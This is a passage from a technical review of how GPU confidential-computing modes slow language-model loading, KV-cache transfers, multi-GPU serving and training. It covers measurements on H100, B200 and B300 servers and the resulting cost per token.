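None of these loads was repeated with confidential mode off. Yin and Wang's "34x model-load slowdown" is the ratio between their slowest and fastest loaders, both in confidential mode. The default loader might be nearly as slow on an unprotected server, or it might be much faster, since TDX slows disk reads and the first use of each memory page. Running it in an ordinary VM would show which is true.

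The result is still useful to operators, because a service that needs about five minutes to start a model cannot easily add servers when traffic rises or recover quickly from a crash. The same five methods took nearly the same times on the RTX Pro 6000, including 287 seconds for the default, so the choice of loader made far more difference than the choice of GPU.

For larger models, the copy itself takes longer. At the speeds Verma and Drean measured on one B300, copying the terabyte of weights they use as an example would take 18 seconds from pinned memory with confidential mode off. With it on, the copy would take between 90 and 250 seconds from pinned memory but only 67 from pageable memory. Several GPUs can each load a share of the model at the same time, which divides these times if the CPU has enough free cores.

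### Switching between models

Asad and Grunseid conclude that slow copies matter only at load time, because the weights and KV cache then stay on the GPU. But a GPU that serves several models in turn has to load a model at every switch. In H100 tests by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, these repeated slow copies reduced throughput by 31–41%.

They timed loading and unloading separately, over repeated runs. Loading took significantly longer in confidential mode, while unloading took 0.004 to 0.01 seconds in both modes. The timings include reading the weights and the tokenizer and allocating GPU memory, but not starting PyTorch.

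The three models differed more in size than their names suggest:

| Model | Size | Copy at 55 GB/s | Copy at 5.8 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 GB | 0.3 s | 2.8 s |
| Gemma 7B | 17.1 GB | 0.3 s | 2.9 s |
| Granite 7B | 27.0 GB | 0.5 s | 4.7 s |

The copy times are calculated, and another group measured the slower speed on an H100. Granite's file is larger because it stores about four bytes per weight instead of two. Converting it to a 16-bit format before loading would nearly halve the data to encrypt.

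The share of time the GPU spent on inference gives a rough idea of how much longer each load took with confidential mode on. It was below half in both modes and about 50% higher with confidential mode off. If it was, for example, 48% with the mode off and 32% with it on, the rest of the time grew from 52% to 68% of the run. The number of switches was similar, so if nearly all of that time was spent loading, the average load took about 30% longer. The drop in copy speed would have caused a much larger increase if loading consisted only of copying, so file handling probably took up much of each load here too.

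### Weights that do not fit on the GPU

Bandwidth matters most when weights cross the link throughout a run. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on an 80 GB H100 with FlexGen, a program that keeps some layers in main memory and copies each to the GPU when the model reaches it. The test used OPT-66B, an older Meta model with 132 GB of weights, so at least 52 GB had to cross the link every time the model ran.

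Confidential mode reduced copy speed on this server from 55.3 to 5.8 GB/s. If copying were the only limit, throughput would fall by the same proportion:

1 − 5.8 / 55.3 = 90%

Across the FlexGen tests, which also included a 4-bit version of OPT-175B, throughput fell by 83–88%. The prediction is close enough to conclude that slow copies caused nearly all of the loss. Throughput fell less during fine-tuning with weights in main memory, by 36% for OPT-30B and 14% for OPT-13B, because the smaller models needed fewer transfers.

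A model can also fit on the GPU but leave too little room for its KV cache. OPT-30B fills about 60 GB, and when memory ran short, the version of vLLM tested paused some requests and moved their cache to main memory. Confidential mode made almost no difference at low request rates, but it reduced performance by 33–53% under heavier load. The paper describes the 53% as a throughput drop in one place and a latency overhead in another. The test recorded latency as the request rate rose, so the figure is probably the drop in the request rate the server could sustain.

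OPT-13B, which leaves more than 50 GB of GPU memory free, lost 15–24% of its performance on long chatbot conversations and under 8% on shorter instructions. Newer models need to move their KV cache less often because it takes up less memory. OPT-30B stores about 1.4 MB per token, roughly ten times as much as Llama 3 8B, whose query heads share keys and values.

### Encrypting data before the GPU needs it

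In confidential mode, a copy call encrypts the data before it returns. Tan and colleagues found that a call for 32 MB took 5.3 milliseconds, compared with 1.4 microseconds with the mode off, when the GPU could fetch the data after the call returned. The GPU often sits idle during encryption. Their system, PipeLLM, encrypts data in advance, while the GPU is still doing other work.

Encrypting data ahead of time is difficult because the CPU and GPU both increment a counter with every transfer. If the CPU encrypts data with counter value 7, the GPU can decrypt it only if it arrives as the seventh transfer. PipeLLM therefore has to predict both which block the program will request and when.

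Language model transfers are fairly easy to predict. FlexGen loads layers in the same order every time. Programs that move the KV cache usually restore the most recently removed request first, or restore layers in the order they were removed. PipeLLM identifies these transfers by size, since they usually exceed 128 KB and ordinary ones are below 8 KB. It encrypts the expected blocks with slightly higher counter values than it needs, to leave room for small transfers in between.

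There are several ways for a guess to be wrong:

- If the program requests the right blocks in a different order, PipeLLM holds them back and sends them in counter order. This works within a group of copies that the program waits for together.
- If the counter value is too high, PipeLLM sends one-byte dummy transfers until the GPU's counter catches up.
- If the GPU's counter has already passed the value, PipeLLM throws the encrypted block away and encrypts the data again.
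- If the program changes the data after encryption, a write-protected page triggers a fault, and PipeLLM discards the outdated copy.

PipeLLM reduced the losses considerably:

| Workload | Loss without PipeLLM | Loss with PipeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| FlexGen, weights in main memory | 83–88% | Under 20% |
| vLLM, OPT-30B, moving the KV cache | 33–53% | 5–14% |
| vLLM, OPT-13B, moving the KV cache | Up to 24% | Under 8% |

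Nearly all of PipeLLM's predictions were correct in the vLLM tests. When Tan and colleagues made every prediction about the order wrong, performance fell by 8.3%. The program still needed the predicted blocks, so PipeLLM could use them after sending dummy transfers. Performance would fall further if a program requested blocks that PipeLLM had not predicted.

Some of the gain comes from using more processor cores. Sending data to the GPU at PipeLLM's top speed of about 40 GB/s would take about seven threads at 5.8 GB/s each. Timing also matters, because with OPT-30B PipeLLM did better on two threads than ordinary confidential mode did on four.

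The 40 GB/s figure is also evidence about what limits encrypted copies. Taking encryption out of the copy call on this H100 raised the limit about sevenfold, so software encryption is the likelier bottleneck for a single program on Hopper. Yin and Wang, however, blame the secure copy channels rather than the cipher.

PipeLLM keeps encrypted blocks in the VM's private memory until it has checked the guess, so the host never sees data encrypted with a value that PipeLLM might use again. But the host can see the dummy transfers, which reveal when the server is moving data and how often its guesses fail. Tan and colleagues leave open how serious that leak is. They also considered storing the encrypted copy and resending it. That would save more work, but the host could recognize repeated data, and could replay old messages unless the design had another defence.

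### Restoring a conversation's KV cache

Many services store the KV cache of an earlier conversation in main memory, so that the model does not have to read the whole text again when the user returns. Yin and Wang tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on a B300, with 1.1 GiB of cache to restore for each request:

| Configuration | TTFT |
|---|---|
| Confidential mode off | 405 ms |
| On, default scheduling | 935 ms |
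| On, synchronous scheduling | 413 ms |

Lower bandwidth explains only about 84 milliseconds of the 530-millisecond increase, since copying 1.1 GiB takes about 21 milliseconds at the normal speed and about 105 at the encrypted speed. Yin and Wang attribute the rest to competition between the restored data and the scheduler's small copies, which share one channel. The recovery under synchronous scheduling supports this explanation.

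That recovery is larger than expected, since 413 milliseconds is only 8 more than the unprotected time and slower copying alone should add 84. Part of the copy may have overlapped with other work, or the unprotected server may have had delays that synchronous scheduling would also remove. The large improvement is convincing, but the remaining 2% overhead is less certain because there was only one run per configuration.

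The alternative to restoring the cache is computing it again. For this model, 1.1 GiB of cache holds about 32,000 tokens. Recomputing it takes around 350 trillion operations, or a quarter of a second at the B300's measured peak and perhaps half a second in practice. With default scheduling in confidential mode, restoring the cache may therefore have been slower than recomputing it. Larger models need far more computation per token, which favours restoring.

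The server can also save time by moving less data out of the GPU. vLLM's default policy copied gigabytes to main memory and later read back only megabytes. Yin and Wang changed it to store only blocks that requests had used at least twice. On an RTX Pro 6000 in confidential mode, this reduced the data copied to main memory from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB and TTFT from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds. The drawback is that if the GPU drops a block before its first reuse, the server has to recompute it.

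### Unified memory

CUDA's unified memory is a simpler way to run a model that does not fit on the GPU. *AutoUVM* (2026) gives the example of 120 GB of data on an 80 GB GPU, where the driver keeps removing the least recently used pages to make room. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *UVM in confidential computing mode* confirms that this still works in confidential mode, with automatic encryption.

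It can be extremely slow. Yang and colleagues' average slowdown of 189 times covers a huge range, from 1.08 times for one program to about 164,000 times for an image filter. Yang and Jog (2026), in *LÆGIS*, traced the process inside NVIDIA's driver to find out why:

1. A kernel touches a page that is not on the GPU, and the GPU records a fault.
2. The driver collects up to 256 faults in a batch.
3. A single driver thread encrypts the data in 4 KB pieces, each of which takes about three microseconds.
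4. The GPU fetches and decrypts the pages, and the kernel continues.

Encryption in this path runs at about 1.3 GB/s, less than half the speed of ordinary encrypted copies on the H100. The driver uses the Linux kernel's encryption functions instead of OpenSSL and does not spread the work over several cores. At 1.3 GB/s, a dense model with 120 GB of weights on an 80 GB GPU would need at least 31 seconds per decode step to bring in the missing 40 GB. If the driver always removed pages shortly before their next use, it would have to transfer all 120 GB at each step, which would take 92 seconds.

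Fetching neighbouring pages in advance (prefetching) reduces page faults but can encrypt data that the GPU never uses. Reducing prefetching raised the number of fault batches from 149 to 1,310 for a matrix multiplication. For a small neural network, fault batches rose by only 8% and the amount of encrypted data fell by 97%. These driver measurements used standard GPU benchmarks, not language models. Large models read their weights in a regular order, so they would probably benefit from prefetching.

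The driver thread was idle 87% of the time on average, waiting for the next faults. Yang and Jog propose using that time to encrypt pages in advance. Unlike PipeLLM, their design stores a separate counter for each 2 MB block in GPU memory, so the CPU can encrypt blocks in any order without predicting the sequence of transfers. In simulations, programs ran 2.2 times as fast on average as they did with ordinary unified memory in confidential mode. The design requires changes to the GPU itself, so operators cannot add it to an H100 or B300 through software.

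## Experiments with several GPUs: serving and training

Operators split a model across several GPUs when it does not fit on one or when one is too slow. The GPUs then exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, which is much faster than PCIe. Confidential mode affects this traffic too, but published throughput losses depend mostly on the software. With eight GPUs, they range from about 3% to more than 50%.

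### What the GPUs send each other

| Method | What each GPU holds | What the GPUs exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every layer | Partial results for every token, usually twice per layer |
| Expert parallelism | Some experts of a mixture-of-experts model | Each token's data, sent to the GPUs with its experts and back |
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model | Nothing when serving; in training, the gradients (proposed weight changes) at every step |
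| Pipeline parallelism | A block of consecutive layers | Each token's data, once at each boundary between blocks |

Tensor parallelism relies on an operation called all-reduce, which adds up the partial results and gives every GPU the sum. A common method arranges n GPUs in a ring and cuts the data into n pieces. The pieces travel round the ring for n − 1 steps while each GPU adds its share, and the finished sums travel round for another n − 1 steps. Each GPU sends

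2 × (n − 1) / n × size of the data

That is 1.75 times the data with eight GPUs and 1.5 times with four.

The size of each all-reduce differs greatly between prefill and decode. Llama 3 70B represents a token with 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB at two bytes each, and its 80 layers need about 160 all-reduces per pass. Each all-reduce covers about 0.5 MB when decoding one token for each of 32 users, and about 17 MB when prefilling a single 1,024-token prompt. A fixed delay on each all-reduce therefore mainly affects decode, while lower bandwidth mainly affects prefill.

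### How Hopper and Blackwell protect NVLink

NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper GPUs to improve performance. In a mode called Protected PCIe, one confidential VM gets all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them, as *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs still goes through encrypted bounce buffers. NVIDIA supports only its own communication library, NCCL, in this mode.

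Giving one tenant all the GPUs in a group keeps other tenants off the NVLink connections between them, but someone with physical access could still tap those connections. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms this, but adds that equipment for reading NVLink may be hard to obtain. Chrapek and colleagues note that secure communication between H100s has to go through the host rather than over NVLink.

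Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware at close to full speed, according to another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* A user there reported that eight B200s worked with encrypted NVLink under NVIDIA's 590 driver.

Tenants on Blackwell also no longer need to rent a whole server. Yin and Wang found that their B300 server could form groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, each of which took 10 to 20 seconds to set up. Two tenants with two GPUs each ran side by side, and neither could see the other's GPUs. However, the host runs the software that configures the switches, and tenants cannot yet verify that software through attestation.

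Two GPUs in one of these VMs exchanged data at 510 GB/s, about 45 times the speed of encrypted transfers between the CPU and one GPU. Yin and Wang did not repeat the test with confidential mode off. When they disabled NVLink, NCCL fell back to an ordinary network protocol and transferred data at about 10 MB/s, so a configuration mistake can slow a model far more than encryption does.

Blackwell's stronger protection also disables multicast, which normally lets NVSwitch chips add up partial results so that each GPU sends its data only once. Verma and Drean explain that confidential mode turns multicast off because Blackwell's switches are outside the protected boundary and cannot read the data. The GPUs then have to do the additions and send more data. Some kernels that make only slight use of multicast stop working altogether. NVIDIA adapted one of them in SGLang to use ordinary shared GPU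 memory.

### Bandwidth and delay on the links

Asad and Grunseid tested the links between four B200s:

| Test | Off | On | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by the copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12.0% |
| Writes by the copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −10.9% |
| Reads by the compute units | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18.1% |
| Writes by the compute units | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18.3% |
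| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −15.7% |
| All-to-all, used for expert parallelism | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −12.8% |
| One small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The figures in the first four rows are probably totals over all 12 sender-receiver pairs, since they are about ten times what one B200 can send.

Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for both all-reduce and all-to-all, but the speeds they report work out to losses of 15.7% and 12.8%. They say the loss is lower than for plain copies because these operations overlap their transfers, which hides part of the overhead. The corrected losses are in the same range as those for plain copies, so the results no longer support that explanation.

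On B300s, Verma and Drean measured an 11% bandwidth loss for large transfers and an extra 10 to 15 microseconds for each small exchange. Their H200s, which do not encrypt NVLink, had nearly the same extra delay, 9 to 13 microseconds, and lost 6% of their bandwidth. NVLink encryption therefore cannot be the main cause of the delay, and it may account for only about half of the bandwidth loss.

Verma and Drean attribute the delay to work that the GPU's secure firmware does for each exchange, which they expect will be hard to avoid in software. But the delay is close to the 12 microseconds that confidential mode adds to a kernel launch on a B200, so the tests may have partly measured the time taken to launch each exchange. If so, CUDA graphs could remove much of the delay.

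### A mixture-of-experts model on B200s

Asad and Grunseid's main serving test supports this second explanation. They ran MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s with tensor parallelism, using SGLang with CUDA graphs and the scheduler patches. The model is a mixture of experts that uses 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token. With one request at a time, a token took 5.8 milliseconds without protection. If the model has 60 layers, it needs about 120 all-reduces per token, so an extra 10 microseconds on each would lengthen the step by about 20%. But the protected server was 2.4% faster, a difference roughly within the noise.

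The most reliable results are for 32 simultaneous requests with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. Asad and Grunseid ran each mode five times in two separate sessions, and the median losses were 3.6% and 2.8%. With four GPUs, the loss was 1.5%.

In confidential mode, four GPUs produced 2,420 tokens per second, 96–97% of what eight produced. An operator with eight GPUs could therefore run two copies of this model, on four GPUs each, and serve almost twice the traffic.

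Short answers made the percentage loss much larger. The last column below gives the extra time needed to finish 32 requests, calculated from the throughput:

| Answer length | Off, tokens/s | On, tokens/s | Loss | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 0.81 s |
| 512 tokens | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 0.80 s |
| 1,024 tokens | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 0.97 s |
| 2,048 tokens, single run | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% | 0.28 s |
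| 2,048 tokens, session one | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% | 0.95 s |
| 2,048 tokens, session two | 2,582 | 2,510 | 2.8% | 0.73 s |

Apart from the single run at 2,048 tokens, confidential mode adds roughly 0.8 seconds in total, or 25 milliseconds per request, whatever the length of the answer. The overhead therefore seems to arise once per prompt. A per-prompt overhead also roughly predicts the effect of load. The loss was about zero with up to eight simultaneous requests and rose to 5.4% with 64 or 128, because the server had to read more prompts in the same time.

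Asad and Grunseid attribute this overhead to encrypted all-reduces during prefill. That fits the timing, but encryption takes time for every byte, so longer prompts should have added more overhead, and they did not. With 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token answers, the extra time was 0.55 seconds per 32 requests. With 32,768-token prompts and 16 requests at once, the protected server was 0.4% faster. These are single runs with about two percentage points of noise, but an overhead that grew in proportion to prompt length would have been obvious.

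The effect of the lower bandwidth is also too small. Even if MiniMax sent as much data per token as Llama 3 70B, a much heavier model to run, the drop from 185 to 156 GB/s would add only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for all 32 prompts.

Slow kernel launches are a plausible alternative explanation. In a VM with eight B200s, a launch takes about 31 microseconds in confidential mode, so about 900 launches per prompt would account for the 25 milliseconds. Prefill could need that many if part of it runs outside CUDA graphs, but Asad and Grunseid did not count the launches.

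Asad and Grunseid attribute the loss to encryption because GPU utilization was higher in confidential mode where throughput was lower, which they take to mean that the GPUs were busy encrypting. However, a GPU that is waiting for another GPU during an all-reduce also counts as busy. Their four-GPU results are also hard to reconcile with their explanation. With 256-token answers, four GPUs lost 15%, about as much as eight, although each GPU sends less data in a four-way all-reduce. Software may therefore be able to remove some of the loss that they call a hardware floor.

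### Longer prompts with and without tensor parallelism

Asad and Grunseid also compared two ways of dividing a model, using 32 simultaneous requests and 256-token answers. They split MiniMax's attention layers across pairs of GPUs, which requires all-reduces. For Qwen3.5-397B, they spread only the experts across GPUs, and each GPU computed attention for its own requests. They turned off overlapped scheduling and some CUDA graphs for both models.

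| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7, tensor parallelism, 4 GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B, no tensor parallelism, 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 4k tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8k tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16k tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32k tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

Asad and Grunseid conclude that long prompts favour expert and data parallelism, because tensor parallelism has to encrypt more attention traffic as prompts grow. Consistent with this, the extra time per 32 requests rose from 0.7 to 3.1 seconds for MiniMax but stayed between 0.5 and 1.2 seconds for Qwen, with no upward trend. Expert parallelism also sends data for every prompt token, so the Qwen result suggests that encrypting this traffic adds little time.

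But the two tests used different models, number formats and numbers of GPUs. The eight-GPU MiniMax server also lost nothing with 32,768-token prompts, even though it used more tensor parallelism. If it had lost time at the same rate as the four-GPU server, its loss would have been about 5%. Running one model both ways would settle the question. Asad and Grunseid also write that pipeline parallelism has almost no overhead. This is probably true because it sends so little data, but they give no measurements.

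### NVIDIA's 98% figure

NVIDIA advertises confidential computing at 98% of normal performance. Its benchmark ran Qwen3.5-397B with 8-bit weights on B300s, using a patched version of SGLang and 1,024-token answers:

| Requests at once | Loss, 1,024-token prompts | Loss, 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
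| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the 14 results reach 98% of normal performance. The average loss is 3.9%, so 96% would be a fairer headline figure. These losses are still small for a large model under heavy load, and they agree well with the MiniMax results.

NVIDIA does not say how many GPUs held each copy of the model. The weights take up about 397 GB, more than the 288 GB on one B300, so each copy must have needed at least two. NVIDIA also measured TTFT but left it out of the table, although the B200 results suggest that much of the remaining overhead comes from processing prompts.

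NVIDIA's baseline may make the losses look smaller because it ran without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up exchanges between GPUs. If that option benefits from multicast, an unprotected server could have run faster than the baseline. Testing with the option on would show how much performance customers lose without multicast.

### Kimi K2.6 with unmodified vLLM

Verma and Drean measured much larger losses on eight B300s with Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. They used unmodified vLLM and tensor parallelism, with one run per mode at each point:

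| Requests at once | Loss on four GPUs | Loss on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

In separate results for eight GPUs, the time between tokens rose by 118% for one request with a short prompt and by 49% for 32 requests with long prompts. More work per step again made the percentage increase smaller.

Verma and Drean attribute the gap between four and eight GPUs to the larger number of exchanges and the loss of multicast. Shorter steps could also explain much of it, since each GPU has less work to do when there are eight. With one request, the same added time per step would produce losses of 41% on four GPUs and 54% on eight if an unprotected step on eight took 59% as long as on four. With four requests, it would have to take 42% as long. Perfect scaling would only reduce it to 50%, so protection must also add more time per step on eight GPUs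 than on four.

Either way, as with MiniMax, a model that fits on four GPUs loses less throughput when run as two copies on four GPUs each than as one copy spread over eight. The choice of serving program matters even more, since losses were far smaller with the adapted TensorRT-LLM. The Kimi figures therefore reflect a particular version of vLLM rather than the limits of encrypted NVLink.

### Training and fine-tuning

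Training involves long stretches of computation, but it also exchanges large amounts of data. Two groups measured it on real eight-GPU servers:

| Study | GPUs | Training run | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 41-billion-parameter dense model, 16-bit | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | The same model, FP8 | 19% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 10% |
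| Verma and Drean | H200 | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 18.0% |
| Verma and Drean | H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32.3% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 21.0% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 29.7% |

Asad and Grunseid instead report the added time per step, which was 13% for the dense model in 16-bit and 24% in FP8, and 11% for the mixture-of-experts model. They summarize the overhead as 10–13% and attribute all of it to encrypted exchanges between GPUs.

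Lower link bandwidth probably explains only part of the slowdown. The dense 16-bit step grew from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. All-reduces took 19% longer with encryption in the link tests, so to explain the whole increase they would have had to occupy about 70% of the unprotected step, without overlapping other work. But arithmetic alone probably took at least 40% of that step, judging by how fast a B300 multiplies large matrices. Slow launches and fixed delays likely account for the rest of the slowdown.

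FP8, an 8-bit number format that is supposed to speed up training, was slower than 16-bit in Asad and Grunseid's test, both with and without confidential mode, so their advice to use 16-bit holds for this set-up. An unprotected FP8 step took 14.5 seconds, and confidential mode added 3.5 seconds, nearly twice as much as it added in 16-bit. Asad and Grunseid argue that FP8 loses more because its steps are shorter while the exchanges stay the same size, but the FP8 steps they measured were longer. FP8 training may need extra small exchanges to keep its number ranges consistent across GPUs, which would fit these results.

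Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Verma and Drean attribute its larger losses to the fixed overhead of each step, since LoRA does less computation but needs much of the same coordination. A rough calculation supports them. Full training does three rounds of multiplication of about equal size: one to make predictions, one to pass the error back through the layers and one to calculate the weight changes. LoRA skips most of the third, so its steps should take about two thirds as long. If confidential mode added the same time to each step in both methods, Llama's 21.0% loss would rise to 28.5% with LoRA, close to the measured 29.7%. The same calculation gives 25% for Gemma, well below the measured 32.3%, so something else must have slowed that run.

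The H200s lost about as much performance as the B300s, even though their NVLink traffic was not encrypted. This is further evidence that encrypted links are not the main cause of the loss, although the two servers trained different models. The groups also used different training software, which may explain why Asad and Grunseid's losses were smaller. Verma and Drean ran each mode once and took the median, typically over 80 to 100 steps.

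*EnclaveX* presents a system meant to protect training and fine-tuning as well as inference, but its benchmarks cover only inference and attestation.

### The 41-fold slowdown

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California report a far larger slowdown in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. In their tests, data-parallel training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and up to 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019.

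NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues emulated the encrypted links by writing their own encryption and authentication routines and running them on the GPUs' general-purpose compute units. They checked these routines against a real H100 in confidential mode, and training times for the language models agreed to within 1.3% on average. But that check used only one GPU, so it could not test how fast encrypted NVLink would be.

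In the emulation, a GPU encrypts and authenticates data when it sends and reverses this when it receives. With n GPUs and k all-reduces per training step, Lee and colleagues count the operations as

4 × k × (n − 1)

GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces per step, or 1,704 operations on four GPUs. The model took up so much memory that each GPU could process only one training example at a time, which left little computation to offset the encryption.

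Sending gradients in larger blocks removed about 90% of the encryption time. Raising the block size from 44 MB to about 430 MB made each transfer take 1.6 times as long to encrypt but cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. With these larger blocks, training on four GPUs took 3.03 times as long as without protection. With default settings on eight GPUs, the emulated slowdown reached a factor of 81.8. Dividing the weights among GPUs instead of copying them all to each had an overhead of only 21% on two GPUs.

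Neither Hopper nor Blackwell works like the emulation. Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted, and Blackwell encrypts it with dedicated circuits that reduce bandwidth by less than 20%. The largest loss measured on a real eight-GPU server, 32.3%, corresponds to a slowdown of about 1.5 times. The emulation is useful as a warning against encrypting GPU traffic in software, but not for estimating training time on an H100 or B200.

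The blog post *GPU Confidential Computing* overlooks this distinction and presents the 41-fold figure as a measurement on the same class of hardware as ordinary H100 benchmarks. Its own estimate assumes that gradients travel at 4 GB/s. NVIDIA gave that speed for encrypted traffic between the CPU and GPU, but gradients within a server normally travel over NVLink.

### Traffic between machines

Larger training runs and some serving systems spread their work over several servers. Normally a network card can read and write GPU memory directly through GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data must travel from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the destination GPU. Both transfers between a CPU and a GPU go through encrypted bounce buffers, at about 10 GB/s per GPU on their server.

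Transfers through a GPU's bounce buffers are much slower than current network cards. NVIDIA lists 800 gigabits per second (100 GB/s) of network bandwidth for each GPU in its Grace Blackwell systems. A 32,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B has 10 GB of KV cache, which would take about 0.1 seconds to transfer at that speed but at least a second through one GPU's bounce buffers. Spreading the cache over several GPUs would shorten both times.

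Services that run prefill and decode on separate servers need this transfer for every request. Asad and Grunseid expect such systems to be harder to build in confidential mode, but they did not test one. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the CPU to be the main bottleneck when training extends beyond one server. Neither group measured traffic between machines, and Yin and Wang left it for later work, so the size of the loss is unknown.

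### What TDISP would change

TDISP would replace the bounce buffers with direct access to the confidential VM's memory. The VM first verifies the device and accepts it into the VM's protected boundary, and a companion standard, IDE, encrypts the PCIe link. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must be able to pass the encrypted traffic through.

If the network card also supports TDISP, it could exchange data directly with GPU memory. However, TDISP would not restore multicast on Blackwell, because the NVLink switches would still be outside the protected boundary.

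Hardware support for TDISP is more advanced than software support. In a 2025 document, Nertney and Mandakolathur list TDISP as an option for Blackwell GPUs with compatible processors, firmware and drivers, but elsewhere they describe it as a future alternative to bounce buffers. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary support was not yet shipping for their B200 system. *EnclaveX* also reports that NVIDIA did not yet support Intel's and AMD's versions of the technology on its confidential GPUs. None of the B200 and B300 results above used TDISP, and there appear to be no public measurements of a language model running with it on an NVIDIA GPU.

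### Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, and NVIDIA lists it as in full production. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection in the rack, including all of NVLink. It also replaces the usual PCIe connection between CPU and GPU with NVLink-C2C, a faster link. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-unencrypted performance" at rack scale.

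Public data are not yet enough to check that promise. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports NVIDIA's own measurements, in which the new rack system delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the previous one on AI agents' coding tasks. This compares two generations of hardware, so it doesn't show how much confidential mode slows either one. A useful test would run the same model on the same rack with confidential mode on and off, and check whether the new NVLink switches can still add up partial results when their traffic is encrypted.

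## Cost calculations: price per token and the protection obtained

A slower server produces fewer tokens for the same hourly price, and some clouds also charge extra for protection. The cost per token combines both effects:

cost per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600)

### One GPU and one CPU at list prices

Wang and colleagues ran their Mozilla tests on Google's a3-highgpu-1g machine, which has one H100, 26 virtual CPUs and 234 GB of memory. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* lists it at $4.79 an hour under flex-start, a discounted way to rent GPUs. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* adds a surcharge for each virtual CPU, gigabyte of memory and GPU, which comes to $0.51 for this machine. The protected server produced 1,239 tokens per second with Mistral 7B, or 4.46 million an hour:

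$5.30 / 4.46 = $1.19 per million tokens

The unprotected server cost $4.79 an hour and produced 5.25 million tokens in that time, or $0.91 per million, so protection raised the cost per token by 30%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the cost rose by 34%, from $1.34 to $1.80 per million tokens. Google had scheduled a flex-start price update for November 2026, so the dollar figures may already be out of date.

Google Cloud's *General-purpose machine type family* lists the c3-standard-44, a CPU machine with 44 virtual CPUs and 176 GiB of memory, at $2.22 an hour, and the TDX surcharge brings it to $2.45. Chrapek and colleagues show their CPU speeds only in charts, but memory bandwidth sets an upper limit. One socket of their server can read at most about 307 GB per second. Generating each token requires reading all 14 GB of Llama 2 7B's weights, so a single user gets at most about 22 tokens per second.

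| Protected machine | Load | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 with TDX, $2.45 an hour | One user | At most 22 | At least $31 |
| H100, $5.30 an hour | One user | 123 | $12 |
| H100, $5.30 an hour | Overloaded | 1,239 | $1.19 |

The one-user GPU speed is Phala's result for Llama 3.1 8B on a slightly different H100, so the comparison is rough. Load changes the GPU's cost per token tenfold, far more than protection does. The C3 machine would need to produce about 570 tokens per second to match the busy H100's cost per token.

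### How a throughput loss becomes extra cost

If protection reduces throughput by a fraction L, each hour yields only 1 − L as many tokens, and the cost per token is multiplied by 1 / (1 − L). A surcharge of r on the hourly price raises the multiplier to

(1 + r) / (1 − L)

| Throughput loss | Extra cost, same hourly price | Extra cost with Google's 10.7% H100 surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 12% |
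| 5% | 5% | 17% |
| 15% | 18% | 30% |
| 26% | 35% | 50% |
| 39% | 64% | 81% |

The surcharge can add more to the cost per token than the slowdown does when the software is well tuned. If the software is badly tuned, a free change of settings can save about as much as the surcharge adds. In Yin and Wang's two comparisons on a B300 with 128 concurrent requests, turning off overlapped scheduling lowered the cost per token by 6% and 13%.

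### Surcharges and reserve capacity

Google's surcharge is about 10% of the list price for both the C3 machine and the H100. But it is a flat amount, and Google's discounts for long commitments apply to the underlying machine. With a three-year commitment, the c3-standard-44 falls to $1.00 an hour. If the surcharge stays at $0.23, protection adds 23% to that price.

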